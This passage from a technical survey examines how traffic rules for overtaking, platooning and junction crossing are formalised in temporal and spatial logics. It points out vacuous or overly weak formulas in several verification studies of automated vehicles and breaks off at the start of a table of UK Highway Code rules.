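Esterle and colleagues also drop the duty to return promptly, because the StVO allows exceptions to keeping right. Drivers may leave the right lane in dense traffic, and outside built-up areas they may stay in the middle of three lanes if there is a vehicle in the right lane "even if only now and then". Esterle and colleagues keep a single rule, which requires a safe distance to the rear vehicle at every lane change, including when a driver pulls out and stays left.

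Since they follow the courts in treating a pass as overtaking, they need a different start and end. Their sequence is "behind, then to the left, then in front", and they use it for § 5(2) StVO, which permits overtaking only at a "substantially higher" speed. A court set the minimum advantage for lorries at 10 km/h, and they apply this figure to cars as well:

behind ∧ next(behind until left until in front) ⇒ faster by 10 km/h until in front

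Read literally, the formula makes overtaking start too early. A driver may follow a lorry for a minute at the lorry's speed, then pull out and pass it 20 km/h faster. The "if" part is already true during that minute, because the driver is behind the lorry and will later pass it. The driver does not yet have the required speed advantage, so the formula classifies an ordinary, lawful manoeuvre as a violation. Starting the requirement at the first step of "left" would avoid this.

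### Overtaking on a grid

Tulcan and colleagues include overtaking among the tests for their HSTL model checker. The ego vehicle starts in the rearmost cell of the right lane of a two-lane grid. The other vehicle, B, stays in the right lane and moves forward by at most one cell per step. The code defines the ego vehicle's moves as follows, with ⊗ for the weak "next", which is true at the last step of a trace.

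- *drive*: @ego ↓v ⊗ @ego Back v, one cell forward.
- *pull out*: @ego ↓v (Front B ∧ ⊗ @ego Back Right v), diagonally forward to the left, and only if B is directly ahead.
- *fast*: @ego ↓v ⊗ @ego Back Back v, two cells forward.
- *return*: @ego ↓v ⊗ @ego Back Left v, diagonally forward to the right.

The intended sequence has six phases, since *fast* occurs twice and the ego vehicle drives normally at the end:

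drive until (pull out ∧ ⊗(fast ∧ ⊗(fast ∧ ⊗(return ∧ ⊗ □ drive))))

If B is directly ahead at the start, the ego vehicle pulls out at once. The table gives the row of each vehicle.

| State | Phase that sets the next move | Ego vehicle | B, if it always moves | B, if it stands still |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | pull out | 1, right lane | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | fast | 2, left lane | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | fast | 4, left lane | 4 | 2 |
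| 3 | return | 6, left lane | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | drive | 7, right lane | 6 | 2 |

A complete pass therefore takes five states and seven rows. But every "next" in the formula is weak, so a trace may stop at any phase after the "until" and still satisfy it. The shortest example is a single state with the ego vehicle in row 1 and B in row 2, which satisfies the formula even though the ego vehicle has not passed B. *Pull out* is true there because B is directly ahead and there is no next step, which makes everything nested inside the weak "next" true.

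This affects the published tests, which use a grid of four rows and maximum trace lengths from two to five states. On four rows the ego vehicle can take at most one fast step before it runs out of road, so none of the traces includes a return. The longest possible trace has four states, so raising the limit from four to five adds no traces. Tulcan and colleagues use the tests to compare the speed of their algorithms, and unfinished passes may be enough for that purpose. To specify overtaking, the formula needs the ordinary "next" in every phase up to the return, and a longer grid.

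The printed code also seems to drop a phase. It passes six phases to a text template with only five slots, and Python ignores the surplus value without warning. The final *drive* would then be lost, and "always" would apply to *return*. The ego vehicle would have to move right at every step, which it can do only once on a two-lane road, so every trace would have to end as soon as the car was back in its lane. The brackets in the same line are also unbalanced, so the listing may differ from the code that ran. On four rows the difference has no effect, because no trace gets that far.

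According to a comment in the code, the ego vehicle returns "when safe", but the formula contains no such condition. The vehicle returns after exactly two fast steps, wherever B is. If B stands still, the ego vehicle could safely return after one fast step, but it has to take the second and returns five cells ahead of B. If B always moves, the ego vehicle returns in the cell directly ahead of B.

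The test has a separate clause, "always, at ego, not B", to discard traces in which the ego vehicle collides with B on its return. With these numbers there are no such traces, because B is one cell ahead when the ego vehicle pulls out, and the ego vehicle then covers six cells while B covers at most four. With only one fast step, or if B could move two cells at a time, the ego vehicle could return into B's cell, and the clause would be essential. Even then, the clause would only discard the bad trace, and the formula would still not allow the ego vehicle to wait one more step in the left lane, as a driver would.

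A return that depends on the gap takes one more condition. Let *clear* stand for @ego Right ⟨Back⟩ B, which is true when B is somewhere behind the cell to the ego vehicle's right. The two fixed steps can then become

(fast ∧ ¬clear) until (clear ∧ return)

In the table, the ego vehicle would still return to row 7 if B always moves, but to row 5 if B stands still. A trace can satisfy this form of "as soon as possible" because the formula requires the return only at the first step at which the lane is clear and does not constrain later steps.

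### Driving faster than the traffic on the left

German law also forbids overtaking on the right. Maierhofer and colleagues formalise this as interstate rule R_I2 without any phases. At every step, and for every other vehicle o:

left of(o, ego) ∧ drives faster(ego, o) ⇒ exception 1 ∨ exception 2 ∨ exception 3

The predicate *left of* is true only while the two vehicles overlap lengthwise. An ego vehicle approaching in the right lane at a much higher speed breaks no rule until its front bumper reaches the other car's rear bumper.

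| Exception | Condition on the vehicle to the left | Condition on the ego vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | In a queue, slow-moving traffic or congestion | Less than 5.55 m/s (20 km/h) faster |
| 2 | Left of a broad lane marking | Right of that marking |
| 3 | On the main carriageway, and in none of the three kinds of slow traffic | On an access ramp |

The third exception excludes slow traffic because the first exception covers a driver on a ramp beside a queue. That driver may pass the queue, but only at a slightly higher speed. A ramp driver beside free-flowing traffic has to accelerate to join it, and the rule sets no limit on the difference in speed.

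The formula's three kinds of slow traffic all use the definition of "in congestion" from the rule against stopping, which requires three slow vehicles ahead. They differ only in the highest speed that counts as slow: 2.78 m/s for congestion, 8.33 m/s for slow-moving traffic and 16.67 m/s for a queue. Any vehicle in congestion or slow-moving traffic is therefore also in a queue, so with these settings the queue predicate alone would produce the same results.

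That predicate depends only on the vehicles ahead, however far away they are. A car in the left lane at 30 m/s counts as part of a queue if three cars at 16 m/s are 150 m ahead of it, and the ego vehicle may then pass it on the right at up to 35.5 m/s. The rule is too strict at the head of a real queue. As with congestion, the first three cars do not count as part of the queue, so the ego vehicle may pass the fourth car, but not the third, at 10 km/h more than the queue's speed.

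R_I2 needs no memory, which makes it easy to monitor, but it covers more than overtaking. A driver who is alongside and slightly faster for one second and then drops back violates R_I2. The rule from Esterle and colleagues prohibits only the full sequence of behind, right and in front, so this driver complies with it. It has exceptions for diverging lanes, acceleration lanes, built-up areas other than motorways, and dense traffic, defined as eight or more vehicles within 20 m.

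Maierhofer's group found that 99.17% of the drivers they checked complied with R_I2. Since each recording lasts only several seconds, many drivers may have complied vacuously, without ever coming alongside a slower vehicle on their left.

### Oncoming traffic

On a country road with one lane in each direction, the passing phase takes place in the path of oncoming cars. *Safe-by-Construction Autonomous Vehicle Overtaking using Control Barrier Functions and Model Predictive Control* (2023) cites a study by German insurers that found an accident rate during overtaking about 50% higher on such roads than where there was no opposing traffic. Two safe lane changes are not enough on these roads, because the opposing lane can be free when the ego vehicle enters it and occupied before the ego vehicle leaves it.

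*Assisting Drivers During Overtaking Using Car-2-Car Communication and Multi-Agent Systems* (2016) calls a manoeuvre safe if the time needed for overtaking, including both lane changes, is shorter than the time to collision with the nearest oncoming car. For overtaking several vehicles at once, the model uses the positions and speeds of the nearest and farthest of them. The condition as stated includes no safety margin. If the ego vehicle and the oncoming car are each travelling at 100 km/h and the two times differ by 0.1 s, the ego vehicle clears the lane when the oncoming car is less than 6 m away.

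Hilscher and colleagues, in their 2013 work on country roads, compare lengths instead. They extend MLSL with a border between the two directions of traffic, and cars may cross it only to overtake, using the lane next to it. The ego vehicle first claims the opposing lane. In addition to the usual potential-collision check, there must be a car c that satisfies two formulas, where a superscript gives the length of a piece of road:

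Original lane: ⟨re(ego) ⌢ (free ⌢ re(c) ⌢ free)^k₁ ⌢ free^d_back⟩

Opposing lane: ⟨cl(ego) ⌢ free^k₂⟩

The length k₁ is the distance the ego vehicle travels while it changes lane and passes c, and d_back is the distance it travels while changing back. The length k₂ is the sum of k₁, d_back and d_max, where d_max is the farthest an oncoming car can travel during the whole manoeuvre.

In the safety proof, the free stretch in the opposing lane shrinks from both ends. The ego vehicle uses up k₁ and then d_back, while the oncoming car uses up at most d_max. In the worst case, their reservations just touch when the ego vehicle leaves the lane. The original lane needs no allowance for the movement of other cars, because the stretch into which the ego vehicle will return is empty at the start, and cars further ahead only move away from it or, at worst, stop beyond it.

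Hilscher and colleagues estimate that a car at 100 km/h takes about 17 seconds to pass one at 80 km/h and travels about 500 m in that time. An oncoming car at 100 km/h covers nearly the same distance, so the opposing lane must be clear for nearly a kilometre, even before the lane changes are included. The formula for the original lane also forbids passing a lorry if another vehicle is anywhere in the next half kilometre, although that vehicle would have moved on by the time the ego vehicle got there. Since the stretch k₁ may contain only one reservation, the ego vehicle can't overtake two lorries in a single manoeuvre.

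These lengths depend on how the ego vehicle intends to drive. *Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles using Assertion Checking* (2021), which turns the British Highway Code's overtaking rules into checks, points out that a check designed for a relaxed manoeuvre reports a violation where a more urgent manoeuvre would still be safe. With Hilscher's figures, and ignoring lane changes and acceleration time, passing at 120 km/h instead of 100 km/h halves the 17 seconds and reduces the free road needed in the opposing lane from about 940 m to about 520 m. However, 120 km/h exceeds the general speed limit of 100 km/h on German country roads.

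The space that is free at the start must stay free, and the protocol relies on messages for this. When the ego vehicle reserves the opposing lane, it announces the manoeuvre. The overtaken car must then keep its speed constant, which is a stricter requirement than the StVO's ban on speeding up while being overtaken. It also refuses requests from other cars to move into the space in front of it. The ego vehicle refuses requests from other cars to enter the part of the opposing lane it needs.

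The group's proof, done by hand, assumes that every car follows this protocol and knows the braking distance of every car in its view. The view has to reach about 1.5 km in both directions, partly so that two drivers who start to overtake towards each other will notice each other. Hilscher and colleagues acknowledge that such knowledge would require very powerful sensors, and no sensor in the car could provide it on a road with bends and hills. In presenting the work, they also assume that messages arrive instantly.

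Under these assumptions, the ego vehicle never has to abort once it has moved out, and the controller gives it no way to do so. While the vehicle holds only a claim, it can withdraw if a potential collision appears or either lane no longer has enough space. Once the claim has become a reservation, the vehicle can only accelerate, pass and return, and it does not check the original lane again before returning. If a tractor turns onto the road from a field, or the overtaken driver speeds up, the specification contains no lawful next step.

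*Planning for Safe Abortable Overtaking Maneuvers in Autonomous Driving* (2021) makes the abort part of the task. Its planner keeps the car's intrusion into the opposing lane as small as safe clearance allows, and it can break off the manoeuvre when oncoming traffic makes it unsafe. To add this to the MLSL protocol, an engineer would need a further condition that holds throughout the passing phase, such as

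⟨free^m ⌢ re(c)⟩

in the original lane, with m long enough for the ego vehicle to drop back and fit in behind c. At present nothing keeps that space open. The ego vehicle gives up its old reservation as soon as it is in the opposing lane, and the helper protects only the road in front of the overtaken car, so the next driver in the line can close the gap.

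## Joining, keeping and leaving a platoon

Vehicles in a platoon drive closer together than independent vehicles safely could, because they exchange messages and coordinate their braking. In the usual design, a professional driver controls the first vehicle and software controls the rest. *Reliable and Efficient Broadcast Routing Using Multipoint Relays Over VANET* (Wang and Lim, 2022) describes a 2012 demonstration by the European project SARTRE, in which three cars followed a lorry at up to 90 km/h with gaps of at most 6 m. Two independent cars at that speed, with equally good brakes and a response time of one second, need a gap of 25 m.

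Short gaps save fuel and road space. In experiments by PATH, a Californian research programme, the lorries behind the leader used 10–15% less fuel. PATH also calculated that platoons of up to ten cars could double or triple the capacity of a lane.

### What a 6 m gap assumes

If two vehicles brake equally hard from the same speed, the gap between them shrinks by the distance the follower travels after the leader starts braking and before its own brakes engage. At 25 m/s (90 km/h), a follower 6 m behind therefore has 0.24 seconds to start braking if it is to avoid a collision. Suppose each vehicle reports its state ten times a second and each message takes 0.1 seconds to arrive. The follower's information is then at most 0.2 seconds old, and the follower travels 5 m in that time. One lost message raises the maximum age to 0.3 seconds and the distance to 7.5 m, which is more than the gap. A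 proof that a platoon is safe therefore needs a limit on consecutive lost messages as well as on delay.

It also needs an assumption about brakes. If the follower can brake at 7 m/s² and the vehicle ahead at 8 m/s², the follower needs an extra 5.6 m even if messages arrive instantly. The vehicles must either drive in order of braking ability, with the weakest in front, or all limit their braking to what the weakest can achieve.

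Verification studies differ in how they model communication. Sirjani and Khamespanah, in *Towards Formal Analysis of Vehicle Platoons Using Actor Model*, assume lower and upper bounds on network delay and use model checking to check whether a given vehicle has enough distance. *Networked Cooperative Platoon of Vehicles for Testing Methods and Verification Tools* (2015) provides a benchmark whose worst case is a switch from fully working communication to none.

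*CIPS* (2026) uses a delay bound to decide when a vehicle must send a message. Its example requires a gap of at least 3 m, and assumes that the gap closes at no more than 8.5 m/s and that a message takes 0.10 seconds to arrive. The gap can shrink by 0.85 m in that time, so the vehicle must send the message while the gap is at least 3.85 m. This threshold depends as much on the limit on closing speed as on the delay. If the vehicle ahead brakes at 8 m/s² and the follower does not react, the closing speed exceeds 8.5 m/s after about 1.1 seconds.

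### The protocol, message by message

*Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (Kamali, Dennis and colleagues, 2016) gives a protocol in which the leader approves every change. The table covers the case of a vehicle joining in front of a member X.

| Step | Message or action | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The joining vehicle asks the leader for a place in front of X | None |
| 2 | The leader tells X to increase its gap | The platoon is below its maximum length |
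| 3 | X reports that there is enough space | The gap is about 17 m |
| 4 | The leader sends its agreement to the joining vehicle | X has reported |
| 5 | The driver of the joining vehicle changes lane by hand | The agreement has arrived |
| 6 | The joining vehicle turns on automatic speed control and closes up | It is in the correct lane |
| 7 | It turns on automatic steering and sends the leader an acknowledgement | It is less than 20 m from the vehicle ahead |
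| 8 | The leader tells X to reduce its gap | The acknowledgement has arrived |
| 9 | X reports normal spacing, and the leader confirms the join | The gap is about 5 m |

A vehicle that joins at the rear needs no gap, so the leader can agree at once if the platoon is in normal operation.

The 20 m condition matters only when a vehicle joins at the rear, because a vehicle that has just entered a 17 m gap is already less than 20 m from the vehicle ahead. The protocol also uses the same gap for every vehicle, which leaves 12 m to spare for a 5 m car but only 0.5 m for a 16.5 m articulated lorry.

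To leave the platoon, a member asks the leader for permission and, after receiving it, increases its distance from the vehicle ahead. When it reaches the maximum spacing, it returns control of speed and steering to the driver, who changes lane. The vehicle then sends the leader an acknowledgement.

The leader never allows a join and a departure at the same time. Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2017) explain why in *Formal verification of autonomous vehicle platooning*, the journal version of the work. Suppose a member opens a gap ahead of itself to leave, while the member behind it opens a gap for a newcomer. If the first member leaves before the newcomer arrives, the two gaps and the space the car occupied become one gap. With gaps of 17 m and a car 5 m long, the combined gap is 39 m. The platoon may then close it just as the newcomer moves in.

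All of the above relies on one fixed leader. *Formal verification of the on-the-fly vehicle platooning protocol* uses timed automata to check a protocol in which the vehicles negotiate who leads.

### Rules about what a vehicle believes

In Kamali's design, each vehicle runs an agent, a program that stores beliefs, goals and plans explicitly. A belief is a stored statement such as "the leader has agreed", which the program adds when a message or sensor reading arrives. The first joining requirement is that a vehicle must not change lane before it has the leader's agreement. With shortened names, the formula is

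□(G *join* → (¬D *change-lane* W B *agreement*))

G means that the vehicle has a goal, D that it performs an action, and B that it believes something. The operator W is a weak "until": the left side must hold until the right side becomes true, or forever if it never does. The paper then gives a special case:

□(G *join* ∧ ¬B *agreement*) → □ ¬D *change-lane*

This means that a vehicle that never receives an agreement never changes lane. It is much weaker than the first formula. If a vehicle changes lane after 5 seconds and receives the agreement after 20, the "if" part is false and the formula is true, although the vehicle has broken the requirement. For brevity, Kamali and colleagues print the other safety rules only in this weaker form:

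| If the vehicle never believes that … | … it never |
|---|---|
| it has changed lane | turns on automatic speed control |
| the leader has agreed to the join | turns on automatic speed control |
| it is close enough to the vehicle ahead | turns on automatic steering |
| the leader has agreed to its departure | turns off automatic speed control |

An engineer who reuses these rules should write each of them with W.

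Two of the rules also differ from the prose requirements. The second joining requirement is that a vehicle must approach the one ahead before "autonomous control is enabled". In the protocol, however, the vehicle approaches under automatic speed control, and the formula requires only that it has changed lane.

The second requirement for leaving is that a vehicle stays under automatic control until it reaches the maximum spacing. The formula refers only to the leader's agreement, so it expresses this requirement only if the leader waits until the vehicle reaches that spacing before agreeing. A note beside the formula describes this order, but in the protocol the leader agrees before the vehicle reaches the spacing.

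Under one liveness property, a vehicle that wants to join and is not yet in the correct lane eventually starts to change lane, provided that the leader eventually answers every request. If the leader's answer gets lost, this assumption is false and the formula holds vacuously.

### Why the proof needed two model checkers

Kamali and colleagues wanted to verify the program that actually runs in the vehicle, so they used AJPF, a model checker that explores the executions of agent programs. Checking a single agent took about 12 hours, which ruled out checking a whole platoon. AJPF also has no clocks, so they built a simpler model in UPPAAL, with a leader and three other vehicles, to check timing. UPPAAL checked the model's properties in less than three seconds.

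The two results can be combined under certain conditions. For AJPF, the group removes all time limits from the models of the vehicle and the radio. This can only add behaviours, so a rule that holds for all behaviours of the simplified model also holds for the original. For UPPAAL, they replace each agent with an automaton that has the same inputs and outputs, assuming that an agent's reasoning takes no time.

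Finally, no formula may put a belief inside a time limit. This excludes rules such as "within two seconds of losing contact, the vehicle believes that it has lost contact", which platoons with short gaps badly need.

UPPAAL confirmed the following properties:

- A joining vehicle receives the agreement only after the gap has opened.
- A request to join in front of a member always leads that member to open its gap.
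- After a request, the leader eventually orders the gap closed, unless the new vehicle is last.
- A completed join takes 50 to 90 seconds, and a completed departure 30 to 50 seconds.

The times do not match the step durations in the text, which are 20 ± 5 seconds for a lane change and 10 ± 5 seconds each for adjusting a gap and for closing up. With those durations, a join, which consists of a lane change and three of the shorter steps, should take 30 to 70 seconds, and a departure should take 20 to 40. The published bounds would fit if every step took between its nominal time and ten seconds more, so the model probably used different durations from those in the text.

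The most important omission from the verified program is the handling of late radio messages. The group designed one procedure to keep the platoon safe during a temporary delay and another to dissolve it if the delay persists, but left both out because AJPF could no longer verify any property with them included. The proofs therefore cover only the decisions of a platoon whose communication works.

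### Adding space for the lane change

The first model treated a lane change as a step that either succeeds or fails, and did not represent the road. Kamali, Linker and Fisher (2018), in *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time*, add a spatial controller based on the claims and reservations of MLSL. When the agent orders a lane change, the controller claims space in the target lane, checks for potential collisions and then reserves the space, as the lane-change automaton of Hilscher and colleagues does. If a potential collision persists after a fixed waiting time, the controller withdraws the claim and reports failure to the agent.

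The agent exchanges the same messages as before, so the group did not have to repeat the 12-hour check. For a leader and four other vehicles, UPPAAL confirmed that the new model never deadlocks, that the time limits still hold, and that joining and leaving are possible. The 2016 list did not include the check that joining and leaving are possible, and without it the time limits could hold only because no vehicle ever completes a join.

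Linker's Isabelle theorem about lane changes establishes the spatial safety property that no two reservations overlap. Combining this theorem with the UPPAAL and AJPF results requires assumptions at each boundary between them.

| Boundary | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Agent and vehicle | Decisions take no time, and the simplified vehicle model includes everything the real vehicle can do |
| Timing and space | A potential collision arises only while some vehicle holds a claim, and it lasts for some time |
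| Spatial controller and speed control | Every vehicle keeps its distance from the vehicles ahead and behind |
| Platoon and other traffic | Other vehicles never reserve space during a potential collision |

In the third row, "distance" causes a serious problem. A reservation contains a vehicle's whole braking distance, which is 39 m at 25 m/s with braking at 8 m/s², so the reservations of two members 5 m apart overlap. At that gap they stay apart only below about 32 km/h, so the theorem does not apply to a platoon at motorway speed.

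Joining in the middle fails for the same reason. At 25 m/s the gap would have to be 83 m long to fit X's braking distance, the new car and the new car's braking distance. In a 17 m gap the controller would always detect a potential collision and abort the manoeuvre.

UPPAAL could not reveal this because its simplified road model has no distances, and a potential collision may or may not occur whatever the size of the gap. The model allows behaviours that are impossible on a real road, and the successful join that UPPAAL found may be one of them.

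An engineer could shorten the reservation to the vehicle's body plus the distance it loses under coordinated braking, which is 5 m for a delay of 0.2 seconds. Disjoint reservations would then rule out collisions only while messages arrive on time and all vehicles brake equally well.

The 2018 constraint on lane changes also needs care with brackets. It is printed as

∀d: ∃c: pc(c, d) → □r(d) ⊥

Linker's original constraint, LC, has brackets around the "if" part. Without them, "there is a c" can be read as covering the whole implication, which makes the formula always true, because c can be d itself and pc(d, d) is false by definition. In the 2018 version, c also ranges only over platoon members, so the constraint does not cover a vehicle from outside the platoon that enters the 17 m gap.

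*A Multi-Agent Spatial Logic for Scenario-Based Decision Modeling and Verification* (2021) extends MLSL with observations by several vehicles and applies UPPAAL to a scenario in which a human-driven vehicle joins a platoon of lorries.

### Joining on a grid

The joining test that Tulcan and colleagues wrote for HSTL uses two lanes. The platoon members stay in the left lane and advance by one cell at every step, and the ego vehicle starts in the right lane. For two members, B and C, the ego vehicle's moves follow this rule:

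□ @ego ↓v ⊗ @ego (Back v ∨ (Right v ∧ (Front B ∨ Front C) ∧ ¬B ∧ ¬C))

At each step, the ego vehicle either advances by one cell or moves sideways into the left lane. It may move sideways only if its new cell contains no platoon member and a member is directly in front. Under a separate clause, □ @ego (¬B ∧ ¬C), the ego vehicle must never share a cell with a member.

Neither clause requires the ego vehicle to join. In the table, B starts in row 3 and C in row 2, and both versions of the ego vehicle's path satisfy the specification.

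| State | B | C | Ego vehicle joins | Ego vehicle drives on alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3, left | 2, left | 2, right | 2, right |
| 1 | 4, left | 3, left | 2, left | 3, right |
| 2 | 5, left | 4, left | 3, left | 4, right |

On a road of five rows with these starting positions for B and C, five traces of three states satisfy the specification, and only two of them contain a join. The missing liveness clause is

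◇ @ego (Front B ∨ Front C)

"Eventually, a member is directly in front of the ego vehicle" is enough here, because members never leave the left lane and the ego vehicle cannot move back to the right. If the ego vehicle could move back, the clause should begin with ◇□, which on a finite trace means the condition holds in the last state.

Adding the clause also shows that the model is restrictive, because all vehicles advance at the same rate and the ego vehicle can neither catch up nor drop back. It can join only if it starts level with a member that has an empty cell behind it. In this example that member is C, so no trace satisfies the full specification if the ego vehicle starts in row 1 or 3.

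The ego vehicle can move in between B and C only if the model allows C to wait, so C's rule "advance by one cell" is replaced with "advance or stay put". If the ego vehicle starts level with B and C waits for one step, the ego vehicle can move in directly behind B. C's wait is the grid equivalent of Kamali's order to increase the gap, but without the messages.

The specification also lets members share a cell. In the largest published test, five members drive on a road of five rows. In a trace of three states, every member must start in the first three rows, so at least two must share a cell. Clauses such as □ @B ¬C would prevent this, but the test would then need a longer road. Shared cells, like the unfinished passes in the overtaking test, do not matter for measuring running time.

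### Disturbances that grow along the line

A platoon can satisfy every rule about positions and still be badly controlled. If the leader slows slightly, each follower has to correct its own gap, and the corrections may grow from vehicle to vehicle. A platoon is string stable if they do not. Let e_i(t) be the difference between vehicle i's gap and its target gap at time t. One simple form of the condition is

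max over t of |e_i(t)| ≤ max over t of |e_{i−1}(t)|, for every follower i after the first

Suppose the first gap is off by 1 m and the error grows by 10% with each vehicle. In the fourth gap the error is 1.3 m, which is harmless if the target is 5 m. In the eighteenth it exceeds 5 m, and two vehicles can collide. Model checking with only four vehicles would miss this. The requirement that errors not grow along the platoon compares the largest errors over a whole drive, so a formula about positions at a single moment cannot express it.

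Messages help because a follower can react to the acceleration of the vehicle ahead before the gap has changed. In the controller that Bernardeschi, Fagiolini and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical model checking of a dynamic vehicle platoon*, use, the target acceleration is

a_{i−1} + k₁(v_{i−1} − v_i)

Here a_{i−1} and v_{i−1} are the acceleration and speed of the vehicle ahead, and k₁ sets how strongly the follower corrects a difference in speed. A second equation sets a target speed to correct the gap. If a_{i−1} arrives late, the follower copies an acceleration that may already have ended.

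Recent studies differ in how they treat that delay. *A Cooperative Implementation of Mesh Stability in Vehicular Platoons* (2026) assumes a constant delay of 0.1 seconds. In its simulations, the platoon stays stable and the errors are nearly the same as with no delay. However, a constant delay is a mild test because real radio delays vary.

*Expected String Stability of Human-Led Vehicle Platoons under Stochastic Communication Delays* (2026) treats the delay as random because real delays sometimes exceed any fixed design limit, and a limit high enough to cover nearly all of them makes the analysis too conservative. The paper derives stability conditions from the delay's probability distribution. These conditions give a guarantee only about the expected disturbance. In a single drive, several slow messages in a row can still make the disturbance grow, so the guarantee cannot replace a proof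 that the vehicles never collide.

### Estimating the chance of a collision

Bernardeschi and colleagues assume that communication is perfect and instantaneous, but vary the road surface. They use statistical model checking, which runs many random simulations and estimates how often a formula holds. Their model has a leader and three followers, which join after 3, 6 and 9 seconds. The first follower leaves after 60 seconds. The safety formula requires each follower still in the platoon to be more than one vehicle length (4 m) behind the position of the vehicle in front.

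None of the 138 simulated five-minute drives on dry asphalt contained a collision. According to the checker, the formula holds with a probability of at least 97%. This is weak evidence of safety, since it is compatible with three collisions in every hundred drives. The leader's target deceleration also never exceeds 0.25 m/s², so the simulations contain no emergency stop.

On ice, with a target distance of 15 m and engine torque limited to 300 Nm, only 459 of 1,271 drives were free of collisions. In one of the other drives, the third follower ran into the second while both were catching up with the leader after the first follower had left. Lowering the torque limit to 100 Nm prevented such collisions only at a target distance of 10 m, the shortest tested.

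Weak engines, however, make it harder to keep the target distance. The group also checked whether the average distances stay within 10% of the target after the first 100 seconds. All pairs of vehicles passed only on dry asphalt with a target of 20 m and a torque limit of 900 Nm. With a limit of 200 Nm, no run passed, even on dry asphalt with the same target.

The check does not cover the departure itself. The model assumes that the leaving vehicle moves into another lane, and from that moment the formula no longer covers it, so a collision during the lane change would not count as a violation.

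### Tolerating gentle impacts

An older criterion, from Lygeros, Godbole and Sastry's *Verified Hybrid Controllers for Automated Vehicles* (1998), allows collisions at low relative speed, because a very short gap leaves little time for a difference in speed to build up. The table applies to two cars travelling at 25 m/s that both brake at 8 m/s², the rear one after a one-second response time.

| Gap at the start | Relative speed at impact |
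|---|---|
| 1 m | 4 m/s |
| 10 m | 8 m/s |
| 24 m | 4 m/s |
| More than 25 m | No impact |

Driving 1 m apart is therefore less dangerous in this situation than driving 10 m apart. With equal brakes, the relative speed at impact is never more than the deceleration multiplied by the response time. If messages cut the response time to 0.2 seconds, the limit falls from 8 m/s to 1.6 m/s.

PATH's design used this idea. According to Wang and Lim, it allowed for low-speed crashes within a platoon but kept the gaps between platoons long enough for the next platoon to stop in time, even in the worst case. As a formula, the criterion for a follower i is

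□(contact(i, i−1) ⇒ v_i − v_{i−1} ≤ v_max)

HSTL cannot express this directly because its states contain no speeds, and "never share a cell" forbids both gentle and violent impacts. The formula also needs a model of what happens after contact, since an impact from behind can push a vehicle into the next one. Lynch (2025), in *Building a Theory of Distributed Systems*, recalls a 1998 project with Lygeros that modelled whole strings of automated vehicles. They proved safety properties by induction and constructed explicit crashes for the conditions under which crashes may occur.

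## Crossing a junction

The rules for following, changing lane and overtaking concern the vehicle ahead, behind or alongside, but at a junction the relevant vehicle may be a different one. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (Haydon, Bondu and colleagues, 2023) cites a case in which an autopilot in the driving simulator CARLA behaved dangerously at an intersection while an RSS library was supervising it. The library failed to prevent this because it applied what is essentially the rule for following. A junction specification has to define the space that two paths share and which vehicle uses it first.

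### Priority on a grid

One of the tests that Tulcan and colleagues use for HSTL is an intersection where one road has priority. The vehicle on that road, B, advances at every step, and the ego vehicle waits only if B is directly in front of it. With B driving from left to right, such a rule can be written as

□ @B ↓w ⊗ @B Left w
∧ □ @ego ↓v ⊗ @ego ((¬B ∧ Back v) ∨ (v ∧ Front B))

The second line is the same as the ego vehicle's line in "safe follow", and only B's direction of travel is new. *Front* is a direction on the grid, not a vehicle's heading, so "B in front" now means B is crossing the ego vehicle's path. The table gives an example on a grid of three rows and four columns, with cells written as (row, column).

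| State | B | Ego vehicle | Ego vehicle's move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2,1) | (1,2) | start |
| 1 | (2,2) | (1,2) | waits, as B is in front |
| 2 | (2,3) | (2,2) | enters the junction |
| 3 | (2,4) | (3,2) | leaves it |

The formula has no proposition for priority. B has priority only because the ego vehicle's line mentions B and B's line does not mention the ego vehicle. To make priority depend on a sign, a traffic light or the order of arrival, an engineer has to add propositions for them.

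Both tests in the second line come after the "next" operator, so they apply to both vehicles' positions one step later. This matters if B can pause. From state 0, the ego vehicle must wait if B advances. If B pauses, the ego vehicle must advance, because it may wait only when B is in front. A model checker chooses both moves together, but a real controller has to choose its own move first, so it would need to predict B's. A more cautious rule would make the ego vehicle wait whenever B could enter the cell ahead, which in this layout is the condition @ego Front Left B.

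The rule also protects B only from being in the same cell as the ego vehicle at the same step. If the ego vehicle starts in column 3, it has to enter the junction directly in front of B at the first step, and B enters the same cell one step later. On a road, B would have to brake if the ego vehicle hesitated.

### Claiming a path through the junction

Urban Multi-lane Spatial Logic (UMLSL), which Schwammberger introduced in 2018, extends the claims and reservations of MLSL to junctions. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (Schwammberger and Vaz Alves, 2021) describes UMLSL and adds traffic signs, pedestrians and human drivers.

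The road network is a directed graph of lane segments and crossing segments. In their example, two roads meet in a square of four crossing segments, c0 to c3. Every car has a path through the graph, and the path of car E leads from lane 6 through c3, c2 and c1 into lane 1. UMLSL treats such a path as one straight "virtual lane", so the operator ⌢ works around a bend, and "ahead" means further along the ego vehicle's own path. A new atom, *cs*, is true on crossing segments. With it, E can check whether a junction is near:

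ca(E) ≡ ⟨re(E) ⌢ (free ∧ ℓ < d_c ∧ ¬cs) ⌢ cs⟩

This is true if a stretch of free lane shorter than d_c lies between E's reservation and the junction.

The crossing controller works much like the lane-change automaton, except that E claims all the crossing segments on its path. In the example, car B is turning and has reserved c3, so the potential-collision check pc(B) is true and E has to withdraw its claim and wait.

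Two cars now conflict if they need the same segment, wherever they come from. Cars going straight in opposite directions can cross at the same time, because one uses c3 and c2 and the other uses c1 and c0. If two cars make E's turn from opposite directions, one needs c3, c2 and c1 and the other needs c1, c0 and c3, so one has to wait. At many real junctions, drivers can turn in front of each other. Smaller segments would allow this but would make the model larger.

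Claiming the whole path at once also prevents gridlock inside the junction. Four cars going straight from four directions need two segments each. If each took its first segment and waited for its second, every car would be waiting for a segment held by the next, and none could ever move. Cars can still block each other before they enter, as in the lane-change protocol, so Bischopink and Schwammberger gave them priorities that rise the longer they wait.

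### Three UK rules in temporal logic

The UK Highway Code has 14 rules for road junctions, numbered 170 to 183. Vaz Alves, Dennis and Fisher had written the first three in LTL before the spatial version existed. With shortened names, and U for "until", the formulas are:

| Rule | Content | LTL formula |
|---|---|---|
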